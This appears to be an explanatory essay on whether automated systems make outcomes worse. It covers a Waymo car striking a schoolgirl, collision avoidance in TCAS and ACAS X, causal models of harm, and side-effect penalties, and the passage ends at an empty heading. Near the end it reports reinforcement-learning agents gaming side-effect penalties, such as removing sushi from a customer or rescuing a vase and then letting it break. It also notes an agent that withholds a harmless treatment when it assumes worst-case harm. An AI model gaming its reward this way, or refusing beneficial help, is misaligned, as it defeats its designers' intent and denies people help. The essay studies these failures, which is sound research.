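At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and drove away empty. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, gives its speed as 17 mph. The limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone beside the school had ended 12 m earlier. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

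Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. The investigators give no impact speed of their own, but they report that the car came to rest almost immediately, which is consistent with Waymo's figure. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

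### How Waymo models an attentive human

Waymo's established model for such comparisons is NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe it in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*. The modelled driver starts with an expectation, for example that nobody will come out from behind the SUV. Analysts mark when the first contrary evidence appears and when the evidence is complete. A statistical model fitted to real crashes and near-crashes converts the interval between those moments into a response time. The driver then brakes, reaching a deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in just under 0.3 seconds, or brakes and swerves.

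This standard is demanding in one way, because the modelled driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, acknowledge that such a driver "does not exist in the human population". But the model copies everything the Waymo car did before the conflict began, including its speed. The modelled human in Santa Monica therefore arrives at 17 mph, whether or not a careful person would have been going that fast. Scanlon and colleagues state clearly that they copied the car's earlier behaviour to isolate the quality of the emergency response, but Waymo's statement about the girl does not mention this choice.

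The size of Waymo's advantage also depends on a small difference in timing. If the car and the modelled human brake the same way, a delay of a quarter of a second raises the impact speed from 6 to 14 mph. In its statement, Waymo does not give the response time it used.

Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated Waymo car avoided 12 collisions and the modelled human 10, and the risk of serious injury was lower with the Waymo car in all 16. These results cannot establish a case-by-case guarantee, because the sample could not include the harms that matter most for one. Every case began as a fatal crash under human driving, so all 16 belong to the row of the 100 encounters from the start where harm happens without the agent, while induced harm belongs to the other row. The study also left out cases in which a car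 behind runs into the Waymo car, so it could not detect harm from braking too hard in front of a tailgater.

### Would a slower car have been a better baseline?

Koopman told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent driver would either have adapted to the chaos of school drop-off, and so never needed a panic stop, or have taken another route. Koopman added that young drivers have quicker reflexes than older drivers but worse safety records. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, asked Waymo to release its video.

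That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation five days after the collision. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the nearby school, the time of day, the other children and the crossing guard. The investigation also covers speed limits and Waymo's response after the impact. The document describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB, which reviewed video, says it was waiting in a queue. The difference affects what a careful driver should have expected, since children often get out of double-parked cars at a school. The NTSB's preliminary account does not yet give a probable cause. In November 2026, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported a separate federal query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

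By a rough calculation, the Waymo car would have stopped before reaching her if it had approached at 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 m earlier. Braking equally hard over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, a reduction of at least 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than 15² = 225. The modelled human braked later and slowed only from 17 mph to 14 mph, a reduction of 17² − 14² = 93. A human with those slower reactions who approached at 11 mph would have hit her at about 5 mph, roughly as gently as the Waymo car did.

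These figures assume she would have appeared at the same distance ahead. They also ignore the extra time a slower car would have given her. She came from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she was almost across its path. A car arriving slightly later might have missed her.

Mobileye's proposed rule for children who run out from behind parked cars would probably count against Waymo too, because it requires the car's average speed to be lower than the child's. The Waymo car averaged about 11 mph even while braking, and a nine-year-old who has just got out of a car is unlikely to be running that fast.

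A driver who chooses their own approach speed is therefore the better baseline for deciding whether the girl was worse off with this car than with a careful human. This baseline matches Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver, whose skill includes anticipating hazards. But nobody has settled how slowly such a driver would have approached. The Waymo car was already 8 mph under the limit, and a critic who picks the speed afterwards can always find one slow enough to avoid the collision. To prevent this, somebody would have to set the speed in advance, perhaps by recording how fast careful drivers pass that school at drop-off time.

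Waymo has since built a model that might help, ReD (short for Reference Driver), which it announced in June with researchers at the Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). ReD constantly updates its predictions of what other road users will do, and it can slow down early to avoid a conflict or respond once one has begun. It is based on active inference, a neuroscience theory that behaviour serves to reduce surprise. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), an earlier version of the research, tested the approach in three quite different traffic scenarios. The announcement contains no result for the Santa Monica collision. Publishing one, with the model free to choose its own speed, would answer Koopman's criticism more directly than the 14 mph figure does.

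### Fewer injuries over 270 million miles

Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a driver in five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. They were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that caused an injury (841 fewer) than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in those areas, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or worse (55 fewer). These figures include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault.

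Outside researchers have also found a large reduction, though a smaller one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The two percentages measure different things, since many police-reportable crashes injure nobody. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and that the worst crashes are too rare for firm conclusions. Even so, as long as conditions on these roads stay similar, there seems to be good support for a guarantee in expectation that the cars do no worse on injuries than the average human driver, though not for the same guarantee against a careful one.

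None of this supports a case-by-case guarantee, because comparing two totals cannot separate prevented harms from induced ones, as in the example of the 100 encounters. A fall of 841 crashes, or 82 per cent, implies that human drivers would have had about 1,025 injury crashes where Waymo's cars had about 185. Anywhere from none to all of those 185 could be induced. The true number is probably low, because in many of them someone must have hit a Waymo car that was doing nothing unusual.

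The totals can also hide differences between places and kinds of crash. In the insurance institute's study, Waymo's cars crashed more often per mile than human drivers in Austin, even though they did much better overall. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes that driverless cars and humans have, and notes that the largest reduction in an earlier Waymo study was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Kinds of crash that decline by less than the average make up a larger share of the crashes that remain, so the remaining risk may fall on different people.

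Counting crashes also misses harm that an agent adds within a crash. The woman in San Francisco would probably have been seriously injured even if the Cruise car had stayed still after running her over. A tally of serious-injury crashes would therefore be the same with or without the dragging.

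## Aircraft collision avoidance: counting the collisions the system itself induces

Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Following its advice can also cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened. Crash totals would not show which collisions TCAS caused, so engineers simulate the same encounters with and without it and count the near-collisions that happen only with it.

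### One climbs, the other descends

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply by radio with their altitude, and estimates when each aircraft will come closest. The system first warns the crew with "traffic, traffic". If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one advises a climb and the other a descent.

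Simulations normally assume that a pilot takes five seconds to respond, then accelerates up or down at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 25 seconds from meeting. A pilot who responds to "climb" in this way gains about 460 feet. If the other crew descends as advised, the aircraft pass about 920 feet apart. If the other crew does nothing, they pass about 460 feet apart. If the other crew climbs in the same way, the aircraft meet at the same height.

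### The risk ratio

A near-collision, in these studies, means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The standard measure of safety compares how often this happens with and without the system:

risk ratio = near-collisions per encounter with the system ÷ near-collisions per encounter without it

A risk ratio of 0 per cent means that the system removes all the risk, and 100 per cent means that it makes no overall difference. The ratio is the sum of unresolved risk, which comes from near-collisions that happen both with and without the system, and induced risk, which comes from those that happen only with it. Engineers calculate each part by dividing its number of near-collisions by the total number that happen without the system.

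Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, calculated both parts for the current version of TCAS. They simulated 500,000 encounters, using a model built from nine months of American radar data. Without TCAS, 31 in every 10,000 encounters produced a near-collision. With TCAS on both aircraft, the results depended heavily on the crews:

| What the crews do | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
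|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the advice | 1.28% | 0.31% | 1.59% |
| One ignores it | 5.34% | 4.27% | 9.61% |

Applied to a million encounters in which both crews comply, these percentages fill in the kind of table that nobody can draw up for road traffic:

| | Near-collision with TCAS | No near-collision with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Near-collision without TCAS** | 40 | 3,060 (prevented) |
| **No near-collision without TCAS** | 10 (induced) | 996,890 |

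TCAS cuts total near-collisions from 3,100 to 50, which supports a guarantee in expectation. The 10 near-collisions it induces rule out a case-by-case guarantee. If one crew in every encounter ignores TCAS's advice, about 166 near-collisions remain unresolved and TCAS induces another 132. The unresolved risk is then about four times as high, and the induced risk about 14 times as high. A crew that follows the advice is therefore at greater risk when the other crew ignores it, but is still much safer than without TCAS.

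The percentages also depend on the traffic in the model. An earlier model of European traffic gave a risk ratio of about 20 per cent when one crew ignored its advice, twice the American figure. Espindle and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the share of aircraft in level flight, which was 60 to 75 per cent in the American model and 35 to 55 per cent in the European one. TCAS has more trouble predicting the height of an aircraft that is climbing or descending. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, gives a more recent figure of 4.9 per cent and notes that this too is a theoretical calculation, not a measurement of real traffic.

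### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On a clear, moonless night, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying north over southern Germany at 36,000 feet. A Tupolev 154 was flying west at the same height, carrying 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona. Zurich air traffic control was responsible for both aircraft. The following times come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

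| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
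| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Boeing's crew had followed TCAS. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was advising a climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and was also handling a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to call Zurich.

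The investigators report that the first advice would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed it accurately. With the standard response, each would have moved about 740 feet in the 36 seconds available, putting them almost 1,500 feet apart. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing's descent alone would have left more than 700 feet between them. The advice failed because the Tupolev descended instead of climbing and stayed at nearly the same height as the Boeing all the way down.

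By the definition used in simulations, TCAS probably induced this collision. Without it, the Tupolev's crew would presumably still have descended as the controller instructed, but the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet. The aircraft would then have passed about 1,100 feet apart, probably avoiding a collision, although the controller had noticed the conflict too late to guarantee the required separation.

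### The rules and the reversal logic

The Tupolev's crew may not have broken a clear rule. The BFU found that the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, were incomplete and partly contradictory. One document preserved pilots' "best judgement and full authority" in choosing how to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The investigators concluded that TCAS could work only if every crew followed its advice immediately and then told the controller.

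ICAO now gives the system's advice priority over a controller's instructions, according to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot's website. EUROCONTROL says that pilots must follow the advice immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and should not try to judge whether it is necessary. These rules reduce the range of actions each crew has to allow for from the other, but only if pilots comply.

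The software had a weakness too. TCAS can reverse its advice during an encounter, for example from "descend" to "climb". The version on both aircraft would do so only if all of these conditions held:

- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.
- The new direction promised a larger gap at the closest approach, and one of more than 100 feet.
- At least nine seconds had passed since the first advice.
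- At least four seconds remained.

The designers wanted to avoid frequent reversals, which would have made crews distrust the system. But two aircraft descending side by side at nearly the same height do not meet the first condition, no matter how long they descend.

EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) records that engineers had already developed a correction in 2000. In a simulation of the accident, the corrected software reversed its advice to the Boeing, and this would have kept the aircraft far enough apart if the Boeing's crew had obeyed. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) estimated that the reversal problem and a second flaw would together cause about one mid-air collision every three years in European airspace, more than 25 times the tolerable rate for equipment failures.

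The second flaw was a spoken instruction, "adjust vertical speed, adjust". It meant the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced it with "level off, level off". According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, the new version also changed the reversal logic to handle cases where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending.

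Even this correction did not improve every encounter. Espindle and colleagues looked at encounters in which one crew ignored its advice and the new version changed the vertical gap. The gap widened in 91 per cent of them and narrowed in the rest. Upgrading was clearly right, but an engineer who had promised to make no encounter worse would have broken that promise by installing the new version.

### Advice calculated from costs

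Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they give a computer a probabilistic model of encounters and a penalty for each bad outcome, and the computer calculates the advice. The model assigns probabilities to second-by-second changes in the two aircraft's vertical speeds. The penalty is very high for a near-collision and much smaller for an alert or a reversal.

The calculation, known as dynamic programming, starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. For each combination of height difference, vertical speeds and time remaining, the computer chooses the advice with the lowest expected penalty from then on. It stores the results in a table for use in flight.

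Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 1. If there will be no later chance to act, an alert is worth giving only if it lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than 0.001. The calculation treats induced and unresolved near-collisions alike, because both carry the same penalty. It minimizes the average penalty, so it can support at most a guarantee in expectation under the modelled probabilities.

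On average the new method does better than TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared the airliner version, ACAS Xa, with TCAS in simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. When pilots followed the advice, the risk ratio was 4.9 per cent with TCAS and between 3.7 and 4.2 per cent with ACAS Xa. When one pilot ignored it, ACAS Xa was about 47 per cent safer than TCAS. ACAS Xa also gave about 60 per cent fewer resolution advisories, which should help pilots take the remaining ones seriously.

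But TCAS was more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. EUROCONTROL judged this acceptable because the loss was about a tenth the size of the overall gain. The comparison did not include European encounters among three or more aircraft, because too few had been recorded to model them reliably. In rare cases, advice that avoids one aircraft can lead a pilot into the path of a third.

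### What the proof assumes

Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues worked out mathematically when ACAS X's advice is certain to prevent a near-collision, and proved the result with a theorem prover. In their basic model, the two aircraft approach each other in a straight line at a constant horizontal speed, and the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed. The pilot responds within an assumed time, then accelerates vertically at or above an assumed minimum until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed.

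*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates their central theorem that the aircraft never collide if they start in a safe situation and the system gives new advice only when that advice passes the safety condition. This holds however often the cycle of advice and movement repeats. In the first version of the model, advice counts as safe only if the pilot will never need any further advice.

Both assumptions matter a great deal. In the earlier example of two level aircraft 25 seconds apart, a pilot who takes 20 seconds instead of five to respond to "climb" gains only about 86 feet, so the encounter is still a near-collision. If the other aircraft also starts to climb, its behaviour falls outside what was assumed, as the Tupolev's did when it descended.

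When Jeannin and colleagues compared the theorem with the advice from a development version of ACAS X, they found counterexamples, where the advice did not meet the safety condition. The proof gives no assurance in these situations, but the aircraft would not necessarily collide, because the system might correct its advice in time or the other aircraft might change course. Optimisation can produce such advice because it allows a small chance of disaster if the expected penalty is low enough.

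A later paper, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), loosens the assumptions about the other aircraft by treating the encounter as a game in which that aircraft makes its own choices instead of following a fixed path. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* addresses the more practical problem of keeping a proof valid when engineers rewrite the model. It transfers the ACAS X theorem from one formulation of the safety condition to another without repeating the whole proof. Researchers have also applied reachability analysis, the Munich group's method for cars, to neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

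### Airliners and drones

International standards for ACAS Xa took effect in November 2022, under ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, prepared rules allowing aeroplanes to use either the new system or TCAS version 7.1. By April 2025 both systems were acceptable in Europe, according to EUROCONTROL, but the versions for drones were not yet approved there.

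ACAS Xu, for larger remotely piloted aircraft, and ACAS sXu, for small drones, can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, and both can carry out their advice automatically. Automatic responses remove the need to assume how a pilot will react. This is an improvement because SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA* found that pilots often do not respond exactly as assumed in TCAS's design. Both systems still depend on assumptions about the other aircraft.

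It also leaves the system dependent on signals that outsiders can interfere with. Small drones with ACAS sXu locate other aircraft mainly from the satellite-derived positions those aircraft broadcast, so someone transmitting false navigation signals could cause the system to give wrong advice. Airliners check the broadcast positions independently, but interference can still trigger a false terrain warning. EUROCONTROL warns that a false terrain warning suppresses advice about other aircraft until ten seconds after it ends.

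### A limit above zero

International experts set safety objectives for these systems that limit both unresolved and induced collisions, as a proportion of the risk that already existed. They did not require zero induced collisions. A system that never gave advice would induce none, but in the example of a million encounters it would also prevent none of the 3,100 near-collisions. Aviation accepts 10 induced near-collisions in exchange for preventing 3,060, and EUROCONTROL tells pilots and controllers that TCAS may itself cause a collision risk.

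This trade-off depends on everyone else staying as careful as before. If controllers relied on TCAS and let three times as many dangerous encounters develop, near-collisions could triple while the risk ratio stayed at 1.59 per cent. Under international guidance, air traffic services should therefore plan and separate traffic as if aircraft had no collision avoidance system.

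## Defining "worse": causal models of harm and penalties for side effects

Aviation engineers can count induced near-collisions because they simulate each encounter twice, with and without the warning system. A doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without treatment, and a household robot that breaks a vase cannot go back and leave it alone. Some researchers therefore use causal models to work out what would have happened otherwise. Others have tried penalising agents in training for changing their surroundings. Both approaches need a baseline and can go wrong when other people are involved.

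### Replaying an event on paper

A structural causal model describes a situation as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from its causes. Some causes lie outside the model, such as a patient's genes or a driver's mood, and the model assigns probabilities to these background factors. Once we know their values, the rules determine everything else. To find out what would have happened under a different action, we first work out which values of the background factors fit what happened. We then change the action and apply the rules again with those same values.

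Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use these models to turn a common philosophical account of harm into a formula. On that account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. If an agent takes action *a* in circumstances *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*a*₀, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*))

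where:

- *a*₀ is the default action, which serves as the baseline
- *y*′ is an outcome that the default action might have had, and the sum runs over all such outcomes
- P(*y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) is the probability that the default would have led to *y*′, given what actually happened
- *U* is the person's utility, a number for how well off they are

The "max" means that only losses count. Swapping the two utilities gives a matching formula for benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that the two are connected:

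average utility with the action − average utility with the default = expected benefit − expected harm

In the 100 encounters at the start, an agent that maximizes only average utility therefore has no reason to prefer preventing four harms and causing none over preventing five and causing one.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Suppose half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated, and so is resistance to Treatment 1. Out of 100 patients:

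| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would live with or without it | 50 | 40 |
| Saved by it | 30 | 40 |
| Killed by it, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Would die with or without it | 20 | 10 |

Both treatments raise survival from 50 to 80 per cent. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 per cent of patients. Half of the patients who die after Treatment 2 would have lived untreated, so the formula gives each death a harm of 0.5. Compared with no treatment, both treatments meet a guarantee in expectation, but only Treatment 1 meets a case-by-case guarantee.

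Richens and colleagues propose that an agent should maximise utility minus λ times the harm, where λ (lambda) sets how strongly it avoids causing harm. One of their examples shows how this differs from penalising variation in the outcome. Alice has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, though the result varies widely. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20, so if Alice would have lost $100, she loses $2,000 instead. One that penalises variation in the return never makes the trade, because it penalises the market's ups and downs even though it did not cause them. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade if λ is about 12 or more.

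Richens and colleagues prove that training an agent with penalties for bad outcomes cannot reliably prevent needless harm if the penalties depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. They construct two environments in which every action has the same outcome statistics, but one action does more harm in one environment than in the other. The penalties are the same in both, so in at least one environment they favour a needlessly harmful action. Retraining the agent in that environment does not help. The theorem shows that such environments exist, but not how often an agent would meet one.

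### What a perfect trial cannot show

Telling the two treatments apart requires knowing how the same patient would have fared with and without treatment. A clinical trial cannot show this, because each patient either gets the treatment or does not. Even a very large trial would show only that 80 per cent of patients survive with treatment and 50 per cent without it.

These figures still limit how much harm is possible. A harmed patient is one who died after treatment but would have lived untreated. The share of harmed patients therefore cannot exceed 50 per cent, the share who live untreated, or 20 per cent, the share who die after treatment. The lower limit is the amount by which treatment reduces survival, which is zero here because survival rises. The trial therefore shows that the share harmed by each treatment is between 0 and 20 per cent. For the same reason, the road statistics in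 the first example were consistent with anywhere from 0 to 6 induced harms.

Richens and colleagues note that an agent can keep its ratio of harm to benefit within the chosen bounds by assuming the upper limit on harm. But the agent may then refuse to help. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, no treatment scores 0.5, and either treatment scores 0.8 − 0.2λ when the agent assumes the worst. If λ is above 1.5, the agent withholds both treatments, even though Treatment 1 harms nobody.

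Narrowing the range requires assumptions about how the treatment works. Richens and colleagues also studied doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to trial data. In this model, lowering the dose slightly from the most effective level cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent. This result depends on how the model links one patient's responses to different doses, which the trials could not measure. In a simulation, the programmer knows every background factor and can measure harm directly, but any simulated people behave only as the programmer expects.

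The same problem affects attempts to learn what an AI system "believes" about harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a system chooses its actions using an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the outcome statistics of every decision. Even an observer who has all those statistics can work out only a range for the harm a decision causes in that model. (The range printed in the paper appears to be a mistake, because it gives the maximum harm when both decisions always succeed. The limits above avoid this.) For example, a medical system that prescribes Treatment 2 could make the same prescriptions whether the treatment harms nobody or a fifth of patients in its internal model.

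Predictions about new situations are even weaker. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns only that something in its environment has changed, but not how, its past behaviour does not rule out any decision. To guarantee that an agent avoids what its own model treats as harm, someone would have to examine that model.

### When someone else would have done it anyway

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use an example to show the problem with asking only whether people would have been better off otherwise. A military drone bombs a refugee camp that it mistakes for a rebel camp, when the real rebels nearby were about to attack and kill all the refugees. The refugees would have died even if the drone had done nothing, so the formula above gives zero harm. A guarantee of no induced harm would therefore permit the bombing, although most people would say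 that the drone harmed the refugees.

Beckers and colleagues use a different test of causation, developed by Halpern. An action causes an outcome if a different action would have led to a different outcome while certain other facts stayed as they actually were. In this case the rebels killed nobody, because the drone had already done so. If we keep that fact and remove the bombing, the refugees live, so the bombing caused their deaths. Beckers and colleagues say that an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

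- The person ends up worse off than a default level of wellbeing.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

If the default for the refugees is being alive, the drone harmed them.

A variant of Richens and colleagues' formula can give the same verdict by excluding any effect the action had through changing what other people did. They apply it to a thief who steals a man's golf clubs moments before another thief would have taken them. But they do not think such effects should always be excluded. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. Most people would say Alice harmed Bob. Now suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot reach them, shoots Bob to spare him. Many would say this did not harm him overall. Both stories have the same causal structure, so no formula that uses only that structure can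 distinguish them. Richens and colleagues conclude that there are different kinds of harm and that the user must specify which one is meant. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the person building the model too much freedom to choose the answer.

The variant also leaves out harm that the agent provokes, which is a serious problem for an agent among strangers. Suppose an automated car drives oddly slowly and another driver swerves around it into a cyclist. If we treat the swerve as fixed, the cyclist gets hurt however the automated car drives, so the car counts as having done no harm. In the Tindall case, the same method would leave out the effect of the police on the man who had been warning traffic.

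The definition by Beckers and colleagues covers both the drone and the slow car, because it lets us hold other people's actions fixed or let them change. But it can also count too much as harm. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have killed the soldier if the officer had tried, and another kills him because the officer does not. If we hold fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier, so under this definition the officer harmed him.

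| Case | Others may react differently | Others act as they actually did | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone bombs refugees just before rebels would have killed them | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Slow car leads another driver to swerve into a cyclist | Harm | No harm | Harm |
| Officer does not attempt a rescue that would have failed | No harm | No harm | Harm |

The "may react differently" column is the most useful for an agent that must not make matters worse through other people. It does not cover the drone case, so a designer would also need to ban such attacks directly.

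### Where the default comes from

The two groups also disagree about the treatments. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), find that Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20 per cent, instead of the other group's 0 and 10 per cent. They compare all the options at once, including no treatment. The figure for Treatment 1 is 16 per cent because 20 per cent of patients die after it and four-fifths of those would have survived Treatment 2. The figure for Treatment 2 counts everyone it kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway.

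Richens and colleagues reply that people do not normally call a medicine harmful just because another would have worked better for some patients. This seems right for a guarantee that an agent will not make things worse. If every missed opportunity counted as harm, the agent could violate the guarantee just by being less than perfect.

Much therefore depends on the default, and neither group has a general method for choosing it. Beckers and colleagues illustrate this with a customer who leaves no tip. In the United States a waiter can expect a tip, so the default includes one and the customer has harmed the waiter. In a country where nobody expects tips, the customer has done no harm. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, because people who disagree about harm can see exactly what they disagree about.

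In their example, an automated car finds a stationary vehicle ahead on a motorway and will hit it in eight seconds. The car's rules allow the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, so there is no time to alert him. The car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob less severely than the collision would have. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him, but it did not "strictly" harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob answers that he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer can therefore get a better verdict by leaving options out of the model.

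The choice of default action can also hide harm. Suppose a doctor follows the standard guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If the default is to follow the guidelines, the formula by Richens and colleagues compares the treatment with itself, so the calculated harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues see this as a flaw. Richens and colleagues answer that anyone who wants to know whether the medicine is harmful should use no treatment as the default. Their answer works, but it means developers should not be allowed to use an agent's normal behaviour as the baseline, because any agent would pass that test.

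When harm is added up across people, a policy that is certain to injure one particular person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of 1,000 people a one-in-a-thousand chance of the same injury. Beckers and colleagues point out that people feel very differently about the two policies, and that it also matters whether the victims all come from one identifiable group. A guarantee about expected harm treats these cases alike unless it is designed to distinguish them.

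### The sushi and the vase

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using numerical rewards that usually cover only the task. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly may knock over a vase because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. Around 2018, researchers hoped to prevent such accidents with a general penalty for side effects, so that designers would not have to list everything the agent should leave alone.

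Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

where β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. They tested several baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square.

One obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and it can do so just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent receives a penalty. It therefore learns to take the dish off the belt, which is the kind of interference the penalty was meant to prevent.

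The inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to prevent it. The Supreme Court made the same kind of comparison in Tindall when it asked how things would have stood if the police had never come.

The inaction baseline fails a different test. A vase is moving along a belt and will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the agent may keep being penalized for as long as the vase is whole. It can end the penalty by collecting the reward, then putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting, and it happened in their experiments whenever the distance measure penalized taking the vase off the belt.

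Their preferred solution is a stepwise baseline, which they take from Turner and colleagues. At each step, it compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back.

| Baseline | Sushi on its way to a customer | Vase about to break |
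|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the sushi away | Rescue brings the world closer to how it was |
| Inaction from the start | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent may rescue the vase, then let it break |
| Inaction for the latest step | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent rescues the vase and stops |

The simplest stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action. The vase breaks only in the simulation that includes the action, so the agent receives a penalty for putting it there.

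### What the stepwise baseline leaves open

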